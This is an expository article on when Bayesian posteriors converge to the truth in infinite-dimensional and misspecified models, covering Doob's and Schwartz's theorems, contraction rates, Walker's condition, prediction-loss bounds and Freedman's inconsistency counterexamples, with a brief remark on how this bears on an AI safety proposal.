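# Bayesian inconsistency in infinite-dimensional and misspecified models

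## Posteriors, priors and what it means to converge on the truth

Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as data come in. It is called consistent when, with enough data, nearly all of the probability ends up close to the truth. Inference about a coin or a die is consistent under very mild conditions, but inference about infinitely many unknown quantities may not be, a failure called Bayesian inconsistency. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) warned in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that in such problems some Bayesians will grow more and more convinced of a wrong answer as the data accumulate. A related problem arises when the hypotheses do not include the truth, so that no amount of data can lead to it.

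### A coin and two priors

In 2002 *The Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin, spun on its edge 250 times, had come up heads 140 times. Green Tea Press' *More Estimation*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses these figures to estimate the coin's chance of heads, x. Each possible value of x is a hypothesis. The prior is the probability that each hypothesis has before the spins. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that in fact turned up, here $x^{140}(1-x)^{110}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which yields the posterior:

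$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

This run of results is about six times as probable if x = 0.56 as it is if the coin is fair. The 250 spins therefore raise the probability of 0.56 about sixfold relative to that of 0.5, whatever their prior probabilities were.

Each hypothesis implies a forecast for the next spin, and the posterior predictive distribution is the average of these forecasts, weighted by posterior probability. For a single spin of a coin, the predictive chance of heads is the posterior mean of x.

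The textbook chapter runs the calculation twice, once from a flat prior and once from a triangular prior that peaks at 50%. Both runs end with a median of 56% and with the same 90% credible interval (a range holding 90% of the posterior), from 51% to 61%. A more stubborn prior makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose one observer starts with a flat prior, while another expects heads only 20% of the time and holds that opinion with the weight of 50 spins. In the usual notation these are beta distributions, with parameters (1, 1) and (10, 40), and updating one only requires adding the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second. As the online textbook Bayes Rules! shows in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, the posterior mean after n spins is then a weighted average:

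$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}\times \text{prior mean} \;+\; \frac{n}{\alpha+\beta+n}\times \text{observed share of heads}$$

The last two rows below suppose that the coin keeps coming up heads 56% of the time.

| Spins | Heads | Posterior mean, flat prior | Posterior mean, stubborn prior | Weight left on the stubborn prior's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 250 | 140 | 56.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
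| 2,500 | 1,400 | 56.0% | 55.3% | 2.0% |
| 25,000 | 14,000 | 56.0% | 55.9% | 0.2% |

In the coin example, enough data will swamp the prior, as statisticians put it, unless the prior rules out the truth. An observer who gives probability zero to the whole range of x above one half will still do so after any number of tosses, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Diaconis and Freedman note that the posterior converges on the true x exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every interval around it.

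### Infinitely many dimensions

A coin is described by one unknown number, the probability of heads. An ordinary die needs five, since its six probabilities must add up to 1. If a die has a face for every positive integer, a hypothesis about it is an infinite list of probabilities that add up to 1, and no finite part of the list determines the rest. Diaconis and Freedman regard this "infinite die" as the simplest natural example of a nonparametric problem, one whose unknown can't be described by any fixed, finite number of parameters. They point out that all the paradoxes of inconsistency already occur in it.

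In regression the unknown is a whole function that links an input to an output. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* describes a case where the input is an endless string of 0s and 1s and the output is yes or no. For example, the input could be a patient's unlimited list of yes-or-no symptoms, and a function f would turn each list into a probability of recovery. The hypothesis space contains every such function, except some that are too irregular for probability theory to handle.

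For the coin, "the prior rules nothing out" means that every interval around every x has positive probability, however short the interval. Requiring positive probability for each exact value of x would be too strict, because x ranges over a continuum and a smooth prior gives each single point probability zero. Extending the idea to the infinite die or to functions requires a replacement for the interval, that is, a rule for when two hypotheses are close. The usual rules classify priors the same way when there are finitely many outcomes but differently when there are infinitely many, so a prior can rule nothing out under one rule and still rule out the truth under another.

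### Three ways of being close

The most lenient rule is weak closeness. Two distributions are weakly close when each of a finite list of bounded continuous functions has nearly the same average under both. A sequence of distributions converges weakly when the averages converge for every such function. For example, if one clock is always exactly right and another is always a thousandth of a second slow, their error distributions have no value in common, but they are weakly close because a continuous function barely changes over a thousandth of a second. Bariletto and Walker (2025) explain in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* that, for ordinary numerical data, weak closeness amounts to closeness of the cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value at or below each point.

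Hellinger distance compares the probability densities themselves:

$$d_h(f,g) = \left[\int \left(\sqrt{f(x)}-\sqrt{g(x)}\right)^2 dx\right]^{1/2}$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to √2 for distributions that do not overlap. For a coin, a sum over heads and tails replaces the integral. A fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time are about 0.10 apart. The two clocks are √2 apart.

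A density that oscillates fast enough separates the two rules even when the distributions overlap everywhere. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, study a family of cosine waves on the interval from 0 to 1. A convenient member is

$$f_k(x) = 1 + \cos(2\pi k x),$$

which swings k times between 2 and 0 around the flat density of the uniform distribution. With k = 100, its cumulative distribution function never strays more than 0.0016 from the uniform one, and larger k brings it closer still, so the sequence converges weakly to uniform. The Hellinger distance from uniform does not shrink. It is about 0.45 for every k. The gap has practical content, too. The wave dips below 1 in a hundred narrow bands that together cover half the interval. A uniform observation lands in one of those bands half the time, and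 an observation drawn from the wave does so only 18% of the time.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected log-likelihood lost per observation by using g when the data come from f:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f,g) = \int f(x)\,\ln\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx$$

If a coin is fair and someone's model gives it a 60% chance of heads, the expected loss is about 0.02 per toss. Losses add while likelihoods multiply, so the expected loss of 20.4 after a thousand tosses corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 700 million to one. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because the order of its arguments matters. Modelling a two-headed coin as fair gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per toss, but modelling a fair coin as two-headed gives an infinite loss, because tails have probability zero under the model. If the truth is uniform and the model is the cosine wave, the loss is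 again ln 2, whatever the value of k.

A small KL divergence forces a small Hellinger distance, and a small Hellinger distance forces weak closeness. Neither implication runs backwards.

### Support, consistency and misspecification

Each rule of closeness gives its own version of "the prior rules nothing out". The weak support of a prior consists of the distributions whose every weak neighbourhood has positive prior probability. The KL support consists of the distributions to which the prior gives positive probability within every KL divergence, however small. In symbols, a true density $f_\star$ lies in the KL support of a prior Π when

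$$\Pi\left(\{f : \mathrm{KL}(f_\star, f) < \delta\}\right) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0.$$

In the infinite die example, the true distribution can lie in a prior's weak support but outside its KL support. Take a prior that first draws a whole number N at random, with every N possible, and then spreads probability at random over the faces 1 to N. Its weak support contains every distribution on the faces, because cutting off a distribution's far tail changes it very little. Now suppose that the true die can land on any face. Each hypothesis gives probability zero to all faces above some N, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, and the data will refute it once one of those faces comes up, as will eventually happen.

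*Posterior consistency* at a given truth means that the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the truth tends to 1 as the sample drawn from that truth grows without limit. Consistency also depends on the type of neighbourhood, and Hellinger consistency is more demanding than weak consistency. *Both necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian exponential consistency* (2008) summarises early results showing that positive prior probability on every weak neighbourhood of the truth does not guarantee even weak consistency, but that KL support guarantees weak consistency, by a theorem of Lorraine Schwartz.

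Consistency is a property of a prior and a truth together, since the same prior can be consistent at one truth and inconsistent at another. Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, the set of truths at which a prior is inconsistent has probability zero under that prior. In his 1963 paper *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman called this result completely satisfactory if the truth is drawn at random from a known distribution. But if the truth is fixed and unknown, and the statistician chose the prior for convenience, the statistician needs to know which truths are the exceptions.

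Some Bayesians reject the idea of a true distribution and treat probabilities purely as degrees of belief. Diaconis and Freedman argue that these Bayesians should still care about consistency. They prove that, under regularity conditions, a prior is consistent at every possible truth if and only if someone with any other prior can be sure that their forecasts will merge weakly with those based on the first prior as both are updated on the same data. The coin table shows a small example of this, where the data swamp the priors. They warn that in problems with very many parameters, the data may swamp the prior very slowly or never, and arbitrary details of the prior can swamp the data instead.

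All of this assumes that the true distribution is among the model's hypotheses. Statisticians call such a model well-specified, and AI safety texts call the condition realizability. A model whose hypotheses don't include the true distribution is *misspecified*. Suppose a trick coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and an observer's hypotheses all treat the spins as independent, with some fixed chance x of heads. Every hypothesis is false, but the posterior still concentrates around x = 0.5, the KL-closest hypothesis, meaning the one that loses the least log-likelihood per spin relative to the truth. After 10,000 spins, the observer's 95% credible interval runs from about 49% to 51%, but the observer still gives heads about a 50% chance on the next spin, which anyone who noticed the pattern could predict with certainty.

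### Good predictions, the right hypothesis and honest uncertainty

What counts as failure depends on what the posterior is used for. Good predictions require the posterior predictive distribution to be close to the true one, but learning how the world works also requires the posterior to concentrate around the right hypothesis.

Achieving the second aim also achieves the first. Bariletto and colleagues show that when the posterior concentrates around the true density in Hellinger distance, the predictive density converges to the true density as well. The converse is false, as the cosine wave shows. If the posterior puts half its mass on $1+\cos(2\pi k x)$ and half on its mirror image, $1-\cos(2\pi k x)$, the predictive density is their average, which is exactly uniform. When the truth is uniform, this forecast is perfect even though both hypotheses are at Hellinger distance 0.45 from the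 truth.

People disagree about how much this matters. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) takes the view that weak consistency would satisfy most people with a statistical or practical decision to make, since anyone who learns the true cumulative distribution function can also learn its derivative, the density. That seems right for questions at a fixed scale, where the hundred bands blur together. But two nearly identical curves can have very different slopes, so recovering the density takes extra smoothing, and someone who reads the density straight off the posterior has not done that smoothing.

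Honest uncertainty is a separate requirement. A 95% credible set, meaning a set of hypotheses to which the posterior gives 95% probability, should contain the truth in about 95% of repeated datasets. The observer of the alternating coin has a very narrow interval, but it cannot contain the truth because no hypothesis in the model is true. Even a well-specified model does not guarantee the right coverage in general. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, credible sets do acquire it as data accumulate. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, notes that this cannot be expected in general outside such models, but he also proves that, with suitable priors, credible sets can be enlarged so that they cover the truth with a probability that tends to 1.

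These distinctions matter for AI safety because some proposals would treat the posterior of a very flexible world model as the correct answer. One is Scientist AI, a system meant to forecast without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state its safety guarantee relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the ground truth. They assume that at least one hypothesis is a correct model of the world, and they grant that the posterior can be wrong if the model is misspecified, the data are too few or the prior is bad.

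## When a posterior provably converges

Several theorems guarantee posterior consistency when the model is well-specified. They differ in what they assume about the prior and in which true distributions they cover. A separate, much simpler result bounds the posterior's prediction errors whether or not the posterior is consistent.

### Doob's theorem

Doob's theorem of 1949 assumes very little. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and different hypotheses must imply different distributions for the data, a property called identifiability. The only other conditions are technical and ensure that the relevant probabilities exist. The hypothesis space may be infinite-dimensional, and the prior can have any shape. Under these conditions, the exceptional set, the set of truths at which the posterior is inconsistent, has prior probability zero.

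*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof, sketched here. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from it. Let B be any set of hypotheses. Given the data so far, the model's expected value for the next posterior probability of B is the current one. This makes the posterior probability a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Its limit is the probability of B given the whole infinite sequence of data. That sequence reveals the true hypothesis, because the long-run frequency of each event equals its true probability and no two hypotheses agree on all of these probabilities. The limit is therefore 1 if the truth is in B and 0 if it isn't. All this happens with probability 1 when the truth is drawn from the prior, so the truths at which it fails must have a combined prior probability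 of zero.

If a class of hypotheses is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list, and each has positive prior probability, then the posterior is consistent at every one of them. The exceptional set has prior probability zero, so it cannot contain any hypothesis with positive prior probability. The set of all computer programs is countable, so a prior can give every program positive probability.

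The argument fails when there are uncountably many hypotheses. A smooth prior gives each single value of a coin's chance of heads probability zero, so Doob's theorem alone can't exclude inconsistency at 0.56 or any other particular value, though for the coin other arguments can. Miller discusses an extreme case that critics of the theorem have raised, in which the prior puts all its mass on one hypothesis. Doob's theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong whenever any other hypothesis is true.

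Miller replies that this only shows what happens with a badly chosen prior. In finitely many dimensions, or in a countable union of such spaces, the exceptions form a set of zero volume if the prior density is positive everywhere. But he accepts that nobody can tell from the theorem whether a given point is an exception. Infinite-dimensional spaces have no ordinary notion of volume, and Freedman's examples showed that the exceptional set there can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

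The assumption of identically distributed data also matters, because the proof needs an infinite sequence of observations to determine the true parameter. In *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008) describe a regression where even an infinite sequence doesn't determine β. Each observation is βx plus standard normal noise, and the inputs x shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum. With inputs of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that sum is 1/3. If the prior for β is a standard normal distribution, the posterior variance falls from 1 towards 3/4 but never below it.

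### Schwartz's theorem

Schwartz's theorem of 1965 concerns one fixed truth, $f_\star$. Let A be the set of hypotheses outside some neighbourhood of $f_\star$. The posterior probability of A tends to zero under two conditions:

- $f_\star$ lies in the KL support of the prior.
- There are tests that can tell $f_\star$ apart from the whole of A.

A test here is a rule $\phi_n$ that uses n observations to accept $f_\star$ ($\phi_n = 0$) or reject it ($\phi_n = 1$). The probability of rejecting $f_\star$ when it is true must tend to zero as n grows, and so must the probability of accepting it when some member of A is true, uniformly over A. Lucien Le Cam showed that whenever such tests exist, there are also tests whose error probabilities are at most $e^{-Kn}$ for some K > 0 once n is large.

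The proof starts by writing the posterior probability of A as a ratio, after dividing every likelihood by the likelihood of the truth:

$$\Pi(A \mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\int_A R_n(f)\,\Pi(df)}{\int R_n(f)\,\Pi(df)}, \qquad R_n(f)=\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{f(X_i)}{f_\star(X_i)}$$

The denominator does not shrink at any exponential rate. For any δ > 0 and any density f with $\mathrm{KL}(f_\star,f)<\delta$, the law of large numbers implies that the average of $\ln f(X_i)/f_\star(X_i)$ tends to $-\mathrm{KL}(f_\star,f)$, which is greater than −δ. So if $R_n(f)$ shrinks, it does so more slowly than $e^{-n\delta}$. KL support means that the set of such densities has positive prior probability, and together they keep the denominator above $e^{-n\delta}$ for all large enough n, however small δ is.

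**The numerator.** Consider only the samples for which the test accepts $f_\star$. Multiplying by $R_n(f)$ and averaging over data from $f_\star$ amounts to averaging over data from f, so

$$E_{f_\star}\!\left[(1-\phi_n)\int_A R_n(f)\,\Pi(df)\right] \le \int_A E_f[1-\phi_n]\,\Pi(df) \le e^{-Kn}.$$

The middle expression is the chance that the test misses a member of A, averaged over the prior. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with so small a mean exceeds $e^{-Kn/2}$ with probability at most $e^{-Kn/2}$. The remaining samples, for which the test wrongly rejects the truth, have probability at most $e^{-Kn}$. Both probabilities have finite sums over n, so with probability one, such bad samples occur for only finitely many n.

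**The ratio.** With δ = K/4, the posterior probability of A is eventually at most $e^{-Kn/2}/e^{-Kn/4} = e^{-Kn/4}$.

KL support is enough for weak consistency because tests with exponentially small error always exist for weak neighbourhoods. If a density lies outside a weak neighbourhood of the truth $f_\star$, at least one of a finite list of bounded functions has a mean under that density that differs from its mean under $f_\star$ by at least some fixed ε. The test computes the sample average of each function and rejects $f_\star$ if any average is too far from its mean under $f_\star$. For a function with values between 0 and 1 and a rejection threshold of ε/2, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each error probability by $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 observations, this bound is $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in 10²².

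*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) compares the two theorems and finds Schwartz's approach easier to extend to new settings than Doob's martingale argument. Kleijn explains how KL support lets us go from a result for almost every truth to a result for a particular one. Suppose the posterior is extremely unlikely to fail under hypotheses within KL divergence δ of the truth $f_\star$. Its probability of failing under $f_\star$ is then at most about $e^{n\delta}$ times as large, plus a remainder that vanishes as n grows. If the failure probability under the nearby hypotheses is exponentially small and δ is small enough, the failure probability under $f_\star$ is therefore also small.

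Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2013) considers densities on an interval of length 1 whose starting point θ is unknown. Two densities with different starting points have infinite KL divergence, because each assigns probability zero to an interval where the other has positive probability. No prior can therefore have all of these densities in its KL support. Yet θ is easy to estimate. If the density is uniform, n observations rule out every θ outside a range whose average length is 2/(n+1), so the posterior puts all its mass in that range.

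### Why Hellinger consistency is harder

The required tests are not guaranteed to exist for Hellinger neighbourhoods. For example, none of the cosine waves $1+\cos(2\pi kx)$ is close to the uniform density in Hellinger distance, and a test can easily distinguish the uniform density from any one wave, but no test can distinguish it from all of them at once. For almost any fixed sample, the likelihood ratios of the waves against the uniform density average nearly 1 over enough values of $k$, so a test that rejects uniformity with high probability under every wave would also reject it with high probability when the data are uniform.

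Tests do exist if the model is small enough. Le Cam and Lucien Birgé showed that a test can separate $f_\star$, with exponentially small errors, from a whole Hellinger ball of densities that lies at a positive distance from $f_\star$. If finitely many small balls cover the model, a statistician can run one test per ball and reject $f_\star$ if any of them does. In Kleijn and Zhao's statement of Schwartz's theorem, KL support guarantees Hellinger consistency if, for every radius, finitely many Hellinger balls of that radius cover the model. The cosine waves violate this condition because they are about 0.6 from one another, so each needs its own small ball.

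Most useful nonparametric models are too large for a finite cover. The remedy is to cover only part of the model, which may grow with the sample size, and to give the rest very little prior probability. Andrew Barron proved with a counterexample that KL support isn't enough without some such restriction.

### How fast the posterior contracts

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, 2000) turned this remedy into a theorem about how fast the posterior converges. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be a radius with $\varepsilon_n \to 0$ and $n\varepsilon_n^2 \to \infty$. The posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if, for some constant $M$, the posterior probability of the set of densities at distance $M\varepsilon_n$ or more from the truth tends to zero. The distance can be Hellinger distance. The theorem requires a constant $C > 0$ and subsets $\mathcal F_n$ of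 the model $\mathcal F$ that meet three conditions.

*Enough prior mass near the truth:*

$$\Pi\left(f:\ \mathrm{KL}(f_\star,f)\le\varepsilon_n^2,\ \ \int f_\star\left(\ln\frac{f_\star}{f}\right)^2 dx\le\varepsilon_n^2\right)\ \ge\ e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$$

*Limited complexity*, where D is the largest number of densities in $\mathcal F_n$ that are all at least $\varepsilon_n$ apart:

$$\ln D(\varepsilon_n,\mathcal F_n)\ \le\ n\varepsilon_n^2$$

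*Little prior mass outside* $\mathcal F_n$:

$$\Pi(\mathcal F\setminus\mathcal F_n)\ \le\ e^{-(C+4)\,n\varepsilon_n^2}$$

The proof follows Schwartz's, with $n\varepsilon_n^2$ in place of $n$. The prior mass near the truth keeps the denominator above $e^{-(C+2)n\varepsilon_n^2}$ with probability tending to 1. The squared logarithm in the prior mass condition limits how far the log-likelihood can deviate from its mean. The complexity condition ensures that the tests exist, because it allows at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ balls, too few to outweigh the small error of each test. Once $M$ is large enough, the test errors and the prior mass outside $\mathcal F_n$ together contribute at most $2e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon_n^2}$ to the expected numerator. The ratio of numerator to denominator is then of order $e^{-2n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which tends to zero.

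With 10,000 observations and a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, the radius is 0.046 and $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is 21.5. The complexity condition allows about two billion distinguishable densities. If C = 1, the prior must put at least 4 parts in ten billion of its mass close to the truth, which is roughly the share each density would get if the prior spread its mass evenly over them. Ghosal and colleagues conclude more generally that a prior that achieves the best rate everywhere should be spread evenly in this sense. If it isn't, the prior-mass condition can be expected to fail at some truths.

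The best rate depends on how smooth the densities are. Suppose they are densities on the interval from 0 to 1 whose square roots have smoothness α. Roughly, α = 1 means that the square root has a bounded slope, and α = 2 means that its slope changes at a bounded rate. The logarithm of D then grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, and setting this equal to $n\varepsilon^2$ gives $\varepsilon_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$.

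| Unknown | Contraction rate | Extra data needed to make the radius ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many parameters, regular model | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Density with α = 2 | $n^{-2/5}$ | 316 times |
| Density with α = 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Density with α = 1/2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |

Ghosal and colleagues construct priors that attain these nonparametric rates at every density in the smoothness class. For each level of resolution, they choose a finite list of densities that approximates the whole class and give every density on the list equal weight. They then mix the lists. No posterior could contract faster than the best non-Bayesian estimator converges, because the centre of a small ball that holds most of the posterior is itself an estimator with the posterior's rate. But the construction uses α, which the statistician has to know or assume. The theorem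 also leaves the constant M unspecified, so it gives the rate at which error falls with more data but not an error bar for a given dataset.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. Kleijn and Zhao show that the requirement on the squared logarithm is unnecessary under a mild extra condition on the model. They give a family of heavy-tailed distributions on the integers for which no prior could satisfy that requirement at every true distribution. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extends the theory to observations that are neither independent nor identically distributed, including Markov processes and some time series. Statisticians have also proved contraction rates for certain neural-network priors.

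### Walker's condition

Walker (2004), in *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency*, found a way to guarantee Hellinger consistency without choosing subsets $\mathcal F_n$. Divide the model into countably many pieces $A_1, A_2, \dots$, each inside a Hellinger ball of some small radius. Together with KL support, it is enough that for every such radius

$$\sum_j \sqrt{\Pi(A_j)} < \infty.$$

The square roots come from a property of likelihood ratios. If the data come from $f_\star$, the expected value of $\sqrt{f(X)/f_\star(X)}$ is at most $1-d_h^2/2$, where $d_h$ is the Hellinger distance between $f$ and $f_\star$. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, the expected value is about 0.995 for one toss and 0.006 for a thousand. Walker applies this to whole pieces. For each piece far from the truth, the square root of its contribution to the numerator starts at $\sqrt{\Pi(A_j)}$,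 and its expected value falls by at least a fixed factor with every observation. If the starting values have a finite sum, the total also falls exponentially, while KL support prevents the denominator from falling exponentially.

If a prior is placed on a numbered list of densities, weights proportional to $1/k^3$ meet Walker's condition because their square roots, proportional to $k^{-3/2}$, have a finite sum. Weights proportional to $1/k^2$ fail it because the sum of $1/k$ is infinite. Doob's theorem already guarantees consistency at every density on the list, whatever the weights, so Walker's condition matters when the list only approximates the true density.

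Walker's condition can be easier to satisfy than earlier ones. One of his examples is a prior on densities of the form $\exp\left(\sum_j \theta_j\phi_j(x) - c\right)$, where the $\phi_j$ are cosine waves of increasing frequency, $c$ is a normalising constant and the coefficients $\theta_j$ are independent normal variables. A previous result required their standard deviations to fall a little faster than $1/j^2$. Walker's condition requires them to fall only a little faster than $1/j$, which allows much rougher densities. However, Choi and Ramamoorthi prove that any prior that satisfies Walker's condition also satisfies one of the older types of condition, with growing subsets of limited complexity. Walker's condition is therefore easier to check, but the underlying restriction is still that a prior must not spread too much probability over too many very different densities.

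### A bound on predictions

If the truth has positive prior probability, a few lines of algebra limit the errors of all the posterior's predictions put together. Let the class of hypotheses be finite or countable, let μ be the true one and let w be its prior probability. Multiplying the successive predictive probabilities of the observations gives the probability m of the whole sequence, which is an average over all hypotheses with their prior weights $w_h$. Dropping every term but the true one can only make it smaller:

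$$m(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_h w_h\,h(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \ge\ w\,\mu(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^n \ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{m(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}=\ln\frac{\mu(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{m(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\ \le\ -\ln w.$$

When we average over data from μ, each term on the left becomes the expected KL divergence between the true forecast and the posterior predictive forecast at that step. The total expected KL loss is therefore at most −ln w, however long the sequence. Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, bases a theory of prediction on this inequality. The data need not be independent or identically distributed.

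Suppose the truth has a prior probability of only $2^{-100}$. The total expected loss is then at most 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), which averages at most 0.007 nats per observation over 10,000 observations. Mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time would produce the same total expected loss, 69.3 nats, after about 3,400 tosses.

Hutter argues that assuming the class contains the truth is not a serious constraint if the class is large enough, such as one that contains every computable distribution. But a larger class leaves a smaller prior probability for each member. If the truth is so complicated that its prior probability is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the bound is about 693,000 nats, or 69 per observation over 10,000 observations, which is too large to be useful.

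Small average losses can also allow a fair number of bad decisions. For losses between 0 and 1, Hutter bounds the extra expected loss of someone who acts on the posterior predictions, compared with someone who knows μ. If the person who knows μ makes 1,000 errors on average in 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, the Bayesian with the $2^{-100}$ prior makes at most about 1,600 on average. The result assumes that the predictions don't influence what happens next.

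The bound also doesn't determine when the losses occur. A false hypothesis might make the same predictions as the truth for a million steps and then confidently predict the wrong outcome. If its prior probability is $2^{-10}$, its advantage over the truth stays at $2^{90}$ to 1 throughout those steps. If the data have refuted all other hypotheses by the time it errs, and the truth predicts the outcome with certainty, the Bayesian loses 62 nats in a single step, which is within the total of 69.3 that the bound allows.

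A smooth prior gives w = 0, which makes the bound infinite. KL support can then replace the assumption of positive prior probability. For independent draws from $f_\star$, let $\Pi_\delta$ be the prior probability of all densities within KL divergence δ of the truth. The proof above kept only μ in the average, and keeping all of these densities instead bounds the total expected loss by $n\delta-\ln\Pi_\delta$. Dividing by n gives a bound on the average expected loss per observation that tends to δ as n grows. Since KL support makes $\Pi_\delta$ positive for every δ > 0, this average tends to zero. Walker proves the related result that, under KL support alone, the Hellinger distance between the predictive density and the truth, averaged over all forecasts so far, tends to zero.

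A version of the bound holds even when every hypothesis is false. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that, on data from any source, the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. But if even the best hypothesis loses 0.02 nats per observation, the bound on the mixture's total loss grows by 0.02 nats with every observation.

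All of these results bound prediction loss, but they don't show where the posterior concentrates, as in the example of the cosine wave and its mirror image. Choi and Ramamoorthi take a prior whose posterior fails to concentrate near the true density, despite KL support, and mix it in equal parts with a prior that puts all its mass on the truth. The truth now has a prior probability of at least 1/2, so the total expected prediction loss is at most 0.69 nats. By Doob's theorem, the posterior eventually concentrates on the truth. But the probability it gives to densities far from the truth does not shrink exponentially, so excellent predictions from the start don't imply that the posterior has already concentrated near the truth.

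## Freedman's counterexamples and how common inconsistent priors are

Schwartz's theorem requires the truth to lie in the prior's KL support. In 1963 Freedman showed that weak support is not enough, even for the infinite die. He built priors whose weak support contains the truth but whose posteriors converge on a wrong distribution he chose in advance. In a case that Diaconis and Freedman mention, the true die follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Under the usual convention, the true probability of face k is $\tfrac14(\tfrac34)^{k-1}$ and the posterior converges on $\tfrac34(\tfrac14)^{k-1}$, so the Bayesian becomes certain that the probability of a 1 is 3/4 when it is actually 1/4.

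### A posterior that settles on the wrong die

Call the true distribution P and the wrong one Q. As Kleijn describes the construction, the prior puts all its mass on two sequences of distributions: $P_1, P_2, \dots$, which approaches P, and $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, which approaches Q. Freedman chose the $Q_m$ so that data from P keep moving posterior mass from each $Q_m$ to the next, and so toward Q. The data also favour later $P_m$ over earlier ones, which on its own would lead the posterior to P. But Freedman made the prior weights of the $P_m$ fall so fast that their combined share of the posterior tends to zero.

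In a simplified version, Q has prior probability 1/2. Let $P_m$ be the true die cut off after face m, with the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The $P_m$ share the other half of the prior in proportion to $2^{-2^m}$, or 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on. The $P_m$ come as close to P as we like and each has positive prior probability, so P lies in the weak support.

A roll of face k rules out every $P_m$ with m below k. The remaining $P_m$ fit the data slightly better than P does, but their prior weights are tiny. No roll rules out Q, although its likelihood relative to P typically falls by a factor of 9 per roll.

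| Rolls | Median highest face | Prior weight of the first surviving $P_m$, roughly | Likelihood of Q relative to P, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $2^{-1{,}024}$ | $2^{-32}$ |
| 100 | 18 | $2^{-262{,}144}$ | $2^{-317}$ |
| 1,000 | 26 | $2^{-67{,}108{,}864}$ | $2^{-3{,}170}$ |

Multiplying the number of rolls by ten raises the typical highest face by only eight, but each extra face roughly squares the prior weight. The posterior therefore converges on Q with probability 1. Kleijn notes that weights with more mass in the tail can restore consistency. If the weights were proportional to $2^{-m}$, the first survivor after 100 rolls would typically have a weight of about $2^{-18}$, easily enough to outweigh Q, and the posterior would converge on P.

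Schwartz's proof fails at the denominator. The tests it needs exist, as they always do for weak neighbourhoods. But every $P_m$ has infinite KL divergence from P, and Q has a divergence of 2.2 nats, so the prior gives no probability to distributions within 2 nats of the truth. The denominator can therefore shrink exponentially, and here it shrinks as fast as the numerator, by a factor of about 9 per roll, because Q soon accounts for nearly all of both.

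Kleijn describes the same failure in terms of events. Suppose the prior covers finitely many hypotheses, where Q gives every face positive probability and each of the others rules one out. The event that all the ruled-out faces turn up is then impossible under every hypothesis except Q, but it eventually happens if the true distribution gives every face positive probability. So the posterior's behaviour under hypotheses near the truth doesn't show how it behaves under the truth itself.

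### The 1965 theorem

Two years later Freedman asked how common such failures are among all pairs of a truth and a prior. His answer uses a topological notion of size. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that avoids the set. The whole numbers, for example, are nowhere dense on the number line. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is *meagre*. The rational numbers are meagre because they are countable and each single point is nowhere dense. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if its exceptions form a meagre set.

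Freedman proved that, for the infinite die, the consistent pairs are meagre. For a typical pair, the expected posterior probability of every nonempty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again as the data accumulate, so the posterior keeps moving from one part of the hypothesis space to another.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) give a full proof in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*. The main idea is as follows.

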